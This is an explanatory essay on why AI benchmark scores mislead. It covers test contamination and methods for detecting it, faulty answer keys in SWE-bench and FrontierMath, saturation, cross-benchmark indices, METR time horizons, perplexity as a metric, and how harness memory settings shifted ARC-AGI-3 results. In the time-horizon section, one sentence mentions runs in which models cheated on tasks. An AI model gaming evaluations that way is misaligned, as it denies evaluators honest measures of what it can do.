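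In the AdTracking contest, on detecting advertising fraud, the organisers accidentally sorted the data so that when several events had the same timestamp, the positive cases came after the negative ones. A model could exploit this order without learning anything about fraud.

Competent teams built both contests, and people discovered the leaks partly because so many entrants were looking for any advantage. Similar leaks could go unnoticed for years in a test that only a few people examine.

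### What leakage does to a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *c* of a benchmark's questions, and its real ability is enough to answer a share *p* of the rest. Its score is

$$\text{score} = c + (1 - c)\,p$$

A model that has memorised none of the test questions and answers each correctly with probability *p* = 0.60 scores 60%. A weaker model that has memorised 30% of the questions and answers the rest with *p* = 0.50 scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.50 = 65% and ranks higher.

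| Real ability *p* | Share memorised *c* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 65% |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 72% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 93% |

The weaker model overtakes the clean one once it has memorised more than 20% of the questions. In general, a model with ability *p*₂ overtakes a clean model with ability *p*₁ when the fraction of questions it has memorised, *c*, is greater than (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (1 − *p*₂). Small leads are therefore easy to erase. If the two models' real abilities are 61% and 60%, the weaker one draws level by memorising 2.5% of the questions.

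Equal contamination does less harm to a ranking. If both models in the first example had memorised 30% of the questions, they would score 72% and 65%, so their order would be right but the lead would be 7 points instead of 10. Memorisation adds less to a strong model's score because the model would have answered most of the memorised questions correctly anyway.

The formula treats memorisation as all or nothing, but a model doesn't memorise every question it sees. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured memorisation with 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary fact that even a very capable model couldn't work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, one given the facts for half the tasks and the other given the facts for the remaining half, then compared them on the same tasks.

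Without the facts, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. With them, they scored between 28% and 36%, although the training repeated each fact 64 times. By the formula, a rise from 25.0% to 35.7% means the model had in effect memorised about 14% of the answers. These results show that the share of questions in the training data can be much larger than *c*, but they are not estimates for commercial models, because Singh applied the extra training at reduced strength. The gains also persisted when Singh reworded the tasks or changed the names and structure of the data.

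The formula can also understate the problem because it assumes that seeing some questions doesn't help a model answer the others. In the MuSR experiment, seeing some questions helped about equally with those questions and with the unseen ones.

### Detecting contamination

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test's text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule, which treats a test question as suspicious if matching runs of eight words cover more than 80% of it. The search requires access to the training data, which outsiders seldom have, and it misses rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' published filters to the semantic duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6%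 of those from MBPP.

Test-makers can also put a unique string of characters, often called a canary, in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. Failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the model never saw the questions, because people who repost a few of them usually omit the string, and a model may have seen the string without memorising it.

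A third method uses the order of the questions. If a model has never seen a benchmark, and its questions are in arbitrary order, the model should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. A tester can compare the published order with 99 random ones. For a clean model, the chance that the published order is the most probable of the 100 is 1%. The tester therefore knows the rate of false alarms, which most methods don't provide. But the test misses questions that appeared in the training data separately or in a different order. It also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, and Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, note that major companies increasingly restrict access to these.

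Other statistical methods pool weak signs of familiarity over many questions. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three of them on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the training data contained. The methods gave the right answer in 201 of 335 evaluations, or 60%, and each had its own weakness:

- *LLM Dataset Inference* checks whether a model finds the suspect questions more predictable than similar questions it has never seen. If the two sets differ in style or difficulty, the method can mistake that difference for contamination. It wrongly concluded that all three sizes of the model OLMo 2 had trained on parts of the benchmarks MMLU and DROP.
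- *Post-Hoc Dataset Inference* generates its own comparison questions, but a benchmark is usually too small to train a good generator. With 2,000 documents, it was right in 12 of 32 cases. With far more text, it was right in 23.
- *CoDeC* checks whether showing a model some examples from a dataset helps it predict the rest. A model that already knows the dataset should gain little. The method gave a benchmark's training questions and test questions almost the same score, so it couldn't tell whether the test itself had leaked.

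Lau and colleagues adapted the idea behind CoDeC so that it needs only a model's answers. They ask a model for the next word at 16 points in a document, first without and then with excerpts from three similar documents. For one patent that a small model had seen in training, the excerpts corrected 2 wrong predictions but made 11 correct ones wrong, apparently by interfering with the model's memory. For a 2025 patent that was new to the model, the excerpts corrected 10 predictions and made 1 wrong. Testing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 requests (100 × 16 × 2).

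On 11 open models, the method scored a dataset from the model's training data higher than one the model hadn't seen about 95% of the time, on average. It did much worse on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as chat assistants instead of continuing the text, which made their results unusable. For a Kimi model and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored close to datasets from 2026. Lau and colleagues think models now predict well-known text so accurately that the extra excerpts change very little. If so, the method will become less sensitive as models improve.

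These detectors currently work best on open models, whose training data anyone can search, and worst on closed models, where they are most needed. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical tests cannot replace disclosure of the training data.

Parallel tests don't require looking inside the model. The tester writes new questions that match the old ones in content and difficulty, then compares the scores. By the formula, the gap should be *c*(1 − *p*), which is 15 points for the weaker model in the first example. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. On MBPP, the model scored 63.0% on the half it had seen and 48.8% on the other, a large enough gap to alert a tester. On MuSR, it scored 87.9% and 87.3%, so a tester would have seen almost no gap, even though both scores were more than 20 points above its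 original 66%.

### The ImageNet re-test

In the best-known parallel test, Ben Recht and colleagues re-tested published image models on new pictures. By 2019, researchers had used the benchmark, ImageNet, in thousands of papers, but the models still ranked in nearly the same order as before, a reassuring result that Sculley and colleagues recount with some surprise.

This may not carry over to language models, because they may have trained on the test questions and answers themselves. ImageNet researchers trained their models on a standard set of pictures that excluded the test pictures. They could learn from the test only by looking at their scores and adjusting their designs, and a score reveals very little about individual answers. In the formula's terms, *c* was close to zero for every ImageNet model.

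Language models also have different training data, so *c* can vary between them, and unequal contamination can change their ranking. The effect of contamination may depend on a model's size too. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a machine-translation study in which contamination affected larger models more. If that is generally true, contamination would exaggerate the lead of large models over small ones.

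The ImageNet result still suggests that heavy use of a benchmark doesn't necessarily make its rankings misleading. Language models with similar exposure to a test could be ranked correctly even if all their scores are too high. But outsiders usually can't tell whether the exposure was similar.

### Knowing the format but not the questions

A parallel test can reveal that a model is familiar with particular questions, but not that it is familiar with the type of question. Chollet and colleagues think that familiarity with the type is now affecting the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks.

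Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Language models receive the grids as rows of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. When the ARC Prize team tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours. The model's written reasoning still included the phrase "Target is Green (3)" and described 6 as magenta, both of which match the colours that ARC-AGI uses.

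The model most likely learned the colour code from training data with many ARC-AGI puzzles or discussions of them. This doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles, since the makers have published hundreds of practice puzzles so that people and systems can learn the format. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't help much by itself, because the model still has to find the rule, but it is a sign that the model may have had a lot of practice with similar puzzles.

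A private test protects against memorised answers, but if the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model with enough practice on the public ones can do well on both. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge-dependent overfitting". They can't tell whether developers gave models this practice deliberately or how much it raised the scores. They also accept that the models show some real ability to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles.

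The score can be misleading even when *c* in the formula is zero, because *p* measures ability at ARC-AGI puzzles rather than at unfamiliar problems in general. New puzzles in the same format wouldn't fix that. The test-makers would have to change the type of task, and developers could then start practising for the new type.

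## How tests stop telling models apart, and scales meant to last longer

A benchmark can stop separating the best models even if none of its questions leak and nobody practises for it. Once those models answer almost everything, only the few questions they miss can tell them apart. This happened in September 2026 to FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Some Tier 4 problems would take a specialist days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the tier. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

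### Near the ceiling

The decimal place in 97.6% is misleading. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 43 problems, but two are public and don't count towards the score, so the figure fits 40 right answers out of 41.

Suppose we treat those 41 problems as a sample of all the problems of the same kind that mathematicians could have written. The simple standard error used earlier for dog photographs would put Astra's success rate on such problems between 93% and 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

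$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the observed score, *n* is the number of problems, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a score of 40 out of 41, the interval runs from about 87% to 99.6%.

Testers can compare two models more precisely by looking at which problems each one solved. Suppose a rival misses the problem that Astra missed and several others. If the two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to have been solved by either. With five such problems, one model or the other would solve all of them 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). With six, this would happen 3.1% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, the rival's score has to fall to 34 out of 41 (83%) before the benchmark shows that it is worse. A rival with 35 right answers (85%) could be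 just as good as Astra.

A score near 100% also barely rises when a model improves. Suppose a new model triples the odds of solving each problem. If the old model had even odds, the score rises from 50% to 75%, or about ten more problems. If the old model's odds were 40 to 1, like Astra's, they become 120 to 1, and the score rises from 97.6% to 99.2%, or less than one more problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a tester would need about 55 problems for each model in the first case and nearly 1,000 in the second. Nobody is likely to write 1,000 problems that each take a specialist hours or days.

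The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where a weak model and a much weaker one both score zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can only compare models that score in the middle of its range, and that models now pass through the middle quickly.

### Questions with wrong answers

These calculations assume that a perfect model would score 100%. If the answer key has errors, or the grading program rejects correct answers, the highest score a model can honestly earn is lower. The benchmark then saturates early, and progress seems to slow as models run out of questions they can get right.

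This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after three engineers independently checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks for problems.

The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the models or the tasks were to blame. The company audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

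- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other correct repairs. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task described a single fault, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But OpenAI calls them "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model could still pass some by guessing well. Tasks that o3 always solved don't lower the maximum score, though their tests may be too lenient.

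A score above the ceiling can therefore be a warning sign. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, equivalent to 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, so the model had evidently learned about the real fix in training.

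OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, with up to 15 turns to draw out what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's ID number. All three had therefore seen some of the tasks, but the probe did not measure how much this raised their scores.

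OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The second audit relied more on AI. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures could be too low.

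The best model scored 80.3%, although no model could honestly score more than 70% if 30% of the tasks were impossible. Part of the gap arises because some faults make tasks easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. Another 24.7% of the tasks are broken in other ways, which would limit an honest score to about 75%. The best model must then have passed some of those tasks too, unless the engineers were too strict. It may have guessed the missing requirements or remembered them. OpenAI doesn't determine which, though its earlier probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

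FrontierMath's problems were original and mostly private, but they had errors too. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The errors affected 42% of the benchmark, including 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4.

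Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch's correction raised all models' scores but left their ranking broadly the same. A wrong answer key marks down every model that finds the right answer, so it lowers scores more reliably than it reorders models. In earlier re-tests, too, rankings held up better than scores. Stable rankings are less reassuring for SWE-bench, because a model that remembers the original repair has an advantage on a faulty task over an equally good model that never saw it.

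All three audits came late. While models are weak, a wrong answer key is hard to notice because nearly every answer is marked wrong anyway. Errors become easier to spot once strong models keep giving the same answer and it is marked wrong. Stronger models also make auditing easier, though an AI reviewer may share the mistakes of the models it is checking. On SWE-bench Pro, the engineers found more faults than the AI-assisted review did, especially tests that checked too little.

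### How long recent benchmarks lasted

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score, at 6.3%. Several other leading models scored zero. Models saturated the tier 14 months later.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% (about August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026 |
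| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 6.3% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Saturated |

The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test, but corrections to the problems explain little of the rise. The new version kept 31 of the original 50 problems unchanged, and o4-mini's 6.3% means it solved about three problems.

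Low initial scores don't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long, especially one like Humanity's Last Exam, which kept only questions that leading models had got wrong. Some of these were questions a model could answer but happened to get wrong. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly and fails during selection, the question stays in the test, and the same model still has a 30% chance on the next attempt, so scores can rise a little before any model improves.

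### Linking many benchmarks

If each benchmark covers only part of the range of ability, researchers can try to join several together. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this with a method that Ho and colleagues developed. It resembles the way exam boards put different years' papers on one scale. The method gives every model an ability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D*, and predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

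$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope *α*, which differs between benchmarks, determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the published scores.

In an example with three models and two benchmarks, both with an assumed slope of 1, the oldest model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and the middle model scores 88%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the oldest model's ability is 0 and the middle model's is 2. The middle model scores only 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty must be 4. The newest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is also 4. We can therefore compare the oldest and newest models even though they were not tested on the same benchmark.

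The comparison depends on the newer model's two scores, and both are near the ends of a benchmark's range, where scores are least informative. Suppose 12% of the questions on the easy benchmark had faulty answers. A score of 88% would then be perfect, and the newer model's ability could be much higher than 2. Faults in the benchmarks carry over into the index, although a single bad benchmark distorts it less when there are many overlapping ones.

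The numbers also have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The index can therefore show that one model improved on its predecessor by more than another model did on its own, at least on these benchmarks, but a score of 160 does not mean that a model is twice as capable as one with 80.

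The larger problem is that the formula represents each model's ability with a single number. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee puts Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scores 164 to Fable's 167. If the index included more programming benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones, Fable could rank above Astra overall.

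*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that after February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Epoch's method is much better suited to tracking progress over years than to picking the best model in a given month. Because the index combines existing benchmarks, it also can't measure an ability that none of them tests, such as learning a new job over several weeks.

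### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with a natural unit, the time a task takes people. Its researchers time skilled people on a varied set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so the researchers fit a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

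In simplified form, the curve is

$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how fast success falls off. If *h* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model has an 80% chance at a one-hour task, a 50% chance at a four-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task. The horizon measures the human time that a task requires. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish in minutes, and it can't necessarily do everything a person does in four hours.

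METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 one of 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small next to a sixtyfold increase. Unlike a percentage score, the horizon has no upper limit in principle. Readers without a technical background can also understand what it means for a model to handle tasks that take a person half a day.

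A shortage of long tasks limits the scale in practice. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's set take people 16 hours or more. If a model succeeded at three of those five, the Wilson interval for its success rate on tasks of that length would run from 23% to 88%. METR therefore reported only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, and considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The curve still gives estimates above 16 hours, but they depend mostly on results from shorter tasks and on the assumption that success keeps falling in the same way.

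Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) estimates that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, a test-maker whose longest useful task takes 16 hours would need 128-hour tasks a year later, each more than three working weeks long. The figures depend on how METR treats runs in which the model cheated. They also come from software tasks, which may not be representative of other work. A model could have a much shorter time horizon in running a school, for example, than in programming.

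### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak or be recorded wrongly in an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician, chose them for their interest and difficulty from 652 open problems on erdosproblems.com. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

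AI systems had already solved several Erdős problems, but these successes were hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that people announce successes but not failures, and rarely disclose the cost or how much human experts helped. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a January 2026 effort to correct for this with a database of attempts. The database showed a success rate of 1% to 2%, with most successes on the easier problems.

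A problem's age isn't a good guide to its difficulty either. It may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody tried it. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao warns that the difficulty of Erdős problems varies by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have had little serious study.

FrontierMath Erdős deals with most of these objections by fixing the problems in advance, giving every model $300 per problem and allowing no human help. When the benchmark launched in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved two of its 68 problems (3%), and four other models solved none. A model that solves none could still have a true success rate of up to 5%, so Astra's two solutions are too few to show that it was better than the others. Scores near zero made the models hard to tell apart, as scores near the maximum do on Tier 4.

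Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't fully prevent contamination. An "open" problem may already be solved in an obscure paper, and Tao has seen this happen several times with problems an AI had supposedly solved. Even a new proof may combine published results, and it can be hard to judge how much of the work the model did.

A test made of open problems can also be used up. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark had been public for less than two months when OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical proofs in October 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that these solved many of the benchmark's problems at once. The proofs were a remarkable result, but OpenAI produced them outside the benchmark's conditions, so they don't give a score comparable to Astra's 3%. They also put answers on the internet, where later models can learn them.

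Using harder problems may not make tests last much longer. According to thezvi's AI newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in November 2026. The proof was written in Lean, and Anthropic later cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If AI systems can solve problems like this, test-makers will struggle to find open problems that the next model reliably can't solve but some later model can.

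Epoch's second collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, takes more account of how hard people have tried to solve its problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, professional mathematicians have attempted each one and failed. The collection also groups problems by how significant a solution would be. Solutions don't have to be in Lean, because each problem has its own checking program. But this limits the collection to problems for which someone can write a checking program without knowing the answer, which rules out much of mathematics.

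Solving an open problem shows that a system can do something no person has done, which no exam with an answer key can show. But open problems are a poor measure of general ability, because each comes from a single field and nobody knows in advance how difficult it is.

### Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

A scale could avoid exam questions altogether. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking how well models predict text. His post, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from the next-word prediction loss *L*, the number that the first stage of training lowers. Perplexity is another way of writing it:

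$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

OpenAI reports *L* itself and calls it log-perplexity. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI tests its base models on text that it kept out of their training data. These models have finished the first stage of training but have not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a later model began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.5 and then to 2.1.

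Pachocki argues that new abilities mostly emerge as base models get better at prediction, so a measure of prediction should stay informative after today's benchmarks saturate. The measure needs no answer key, and it can use the company's private code, which is unlikely to have leaked into training data. It also changes smoothly, whereas a benchmark may show no progress until a model suddenly begins to pass.

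But perplexity doesn't show which abilities will emerge, or when. Pachocki himself writes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which values. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, which makes his forecast difficult to test.

A more serious problem is that perplexity can miss most of the progress in a period. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step before answering, which made them far more capable without improving their next-word predictions. Even the earlier GPT-5 scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. Perplexity alone therefore can't measure general ability.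 Pachocki lists this among the metric's weaknesses.

He also admits that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some text is unpredictable, so *L* can't reach zero. The same drop in the published *L* could therefore represent very different amounts of progress. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 8% of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.30, but 20% if the minimum is 0.60.

Comparing companies is harder still, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. One divides the passage into 25 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 20 and reports 1.00. Dividing by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens removes the difference:

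$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\text{bytes of text} \times \ln 2}$$

If each character takes one byte, both models get 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, recommends this measure for comparing companies. He published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are comparable because Microsoft divides text the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Most other developers divide text differently and don't have that permission. thezvi also mentions a worry that OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change in how its models divided text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

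Bits per byte still depends on the choice of text. A model trained on more code like OpenAI's would do better on OpenAI's test without being better at anything else. Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 out of the comparison because he considers their performance on code a poor guide to their general abilities.

Other researchers mostly welcomed the disclosure but were more cautious about the metric. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph, which shows rapid improvement in 2026, might be an artefact of the measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate.

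Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better monitor what their models do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A developer that reached a perplexity limit could also respond by shifting its effort from improving its base model to later training, which could make the model more capable without changing its perplexity.

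## What else a score depends on

A tester can change a model's score without changing the model or the questions. The tester decides what the model sees, how much it can remember, how many attempts it gets, how much it may spend on computing, and what to do if it cheats. A table with one number beside each model's name usually leaves out these decisions.

The other things a score depends on matter most in long tasks, where a small handicap adds up over hundreds of steps. ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC-AGI benchmarks, consists of games without instructions. Each turn, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and picks an action, and it has to discover what the controls do and how to win. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should present the grids. The harness can pass them on as pictures, rows of symbols, lists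 of objects or a record of what changed since the last turn. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) treats a test as different if even the description is reworded or a picture is missing, so it keeps the wording and the use of pictures fixed when it compares systems.

### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The result puzzled the company because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to how the official harness handled the model's memory.

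Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the harness deleted that reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI switched on *retained reasoning*, which keeps the reasoning in the conversation.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 grids fit within that limit. People need about 50 actions to finish the sixth level of one public game, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model finished it. OpenAI replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises older material.

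With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same scale, which rewards finishing in few actions.

The official 7.8% comes from hidden games, which are harder than the public ones used for the 38.3%. The settings multiplied the score by 2.9, and the easier games account for the rest of the fivefold difference. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the 30.2% is an official score on the hidden games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

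A fault in the harness can easily look like a fault in the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, written before OpenAI's post, examined recordings of games to find how models fail. It says the games require several abilities, including carrying lessons from one level to the next. A model will seem bad at this if its harness keeps deleting what it has worked out. OpenAI's staff got the same impression from the recordings at first, and wrote that Sol "didn't appear too bright".

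François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that he still rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. But he accepts general settings that a company offers to all its customers and didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3. Companies would then be using different settings, which he called "a potential parity issue", but he accepts this if testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder takes his reply as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

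ARC Prize had used the same plain harness for every model so that the comparison would be fair, but identical treatment doesn't affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so their scores drop a lot when a harness removes it. The drop would be much smaller for a model that had learned to write everything important in its visible replies.

### Astra's two scores

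When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways on the hidden games. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score and a cost for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

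| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

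The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so changing the harness alone raised the score by about 36 points.

The harness that produced the better score also cost less to run. Over the 55 games in this hidden set, Astra at maximum effort cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and $315 in the other. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

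Reasoning effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter harness, where every score was above 96%. It mattered much more in the Standard harness, where Astra would have ranked below Claude Opus 5 at low effort and far above it at high effort. Astra even scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain.

ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares companies' models through one minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. A customer would care more about the second result. Perhaps anyone comparing Astra with people would too, since a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking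 a minute ago, and nobody regards that as outside help.

### Harnesses built for the test

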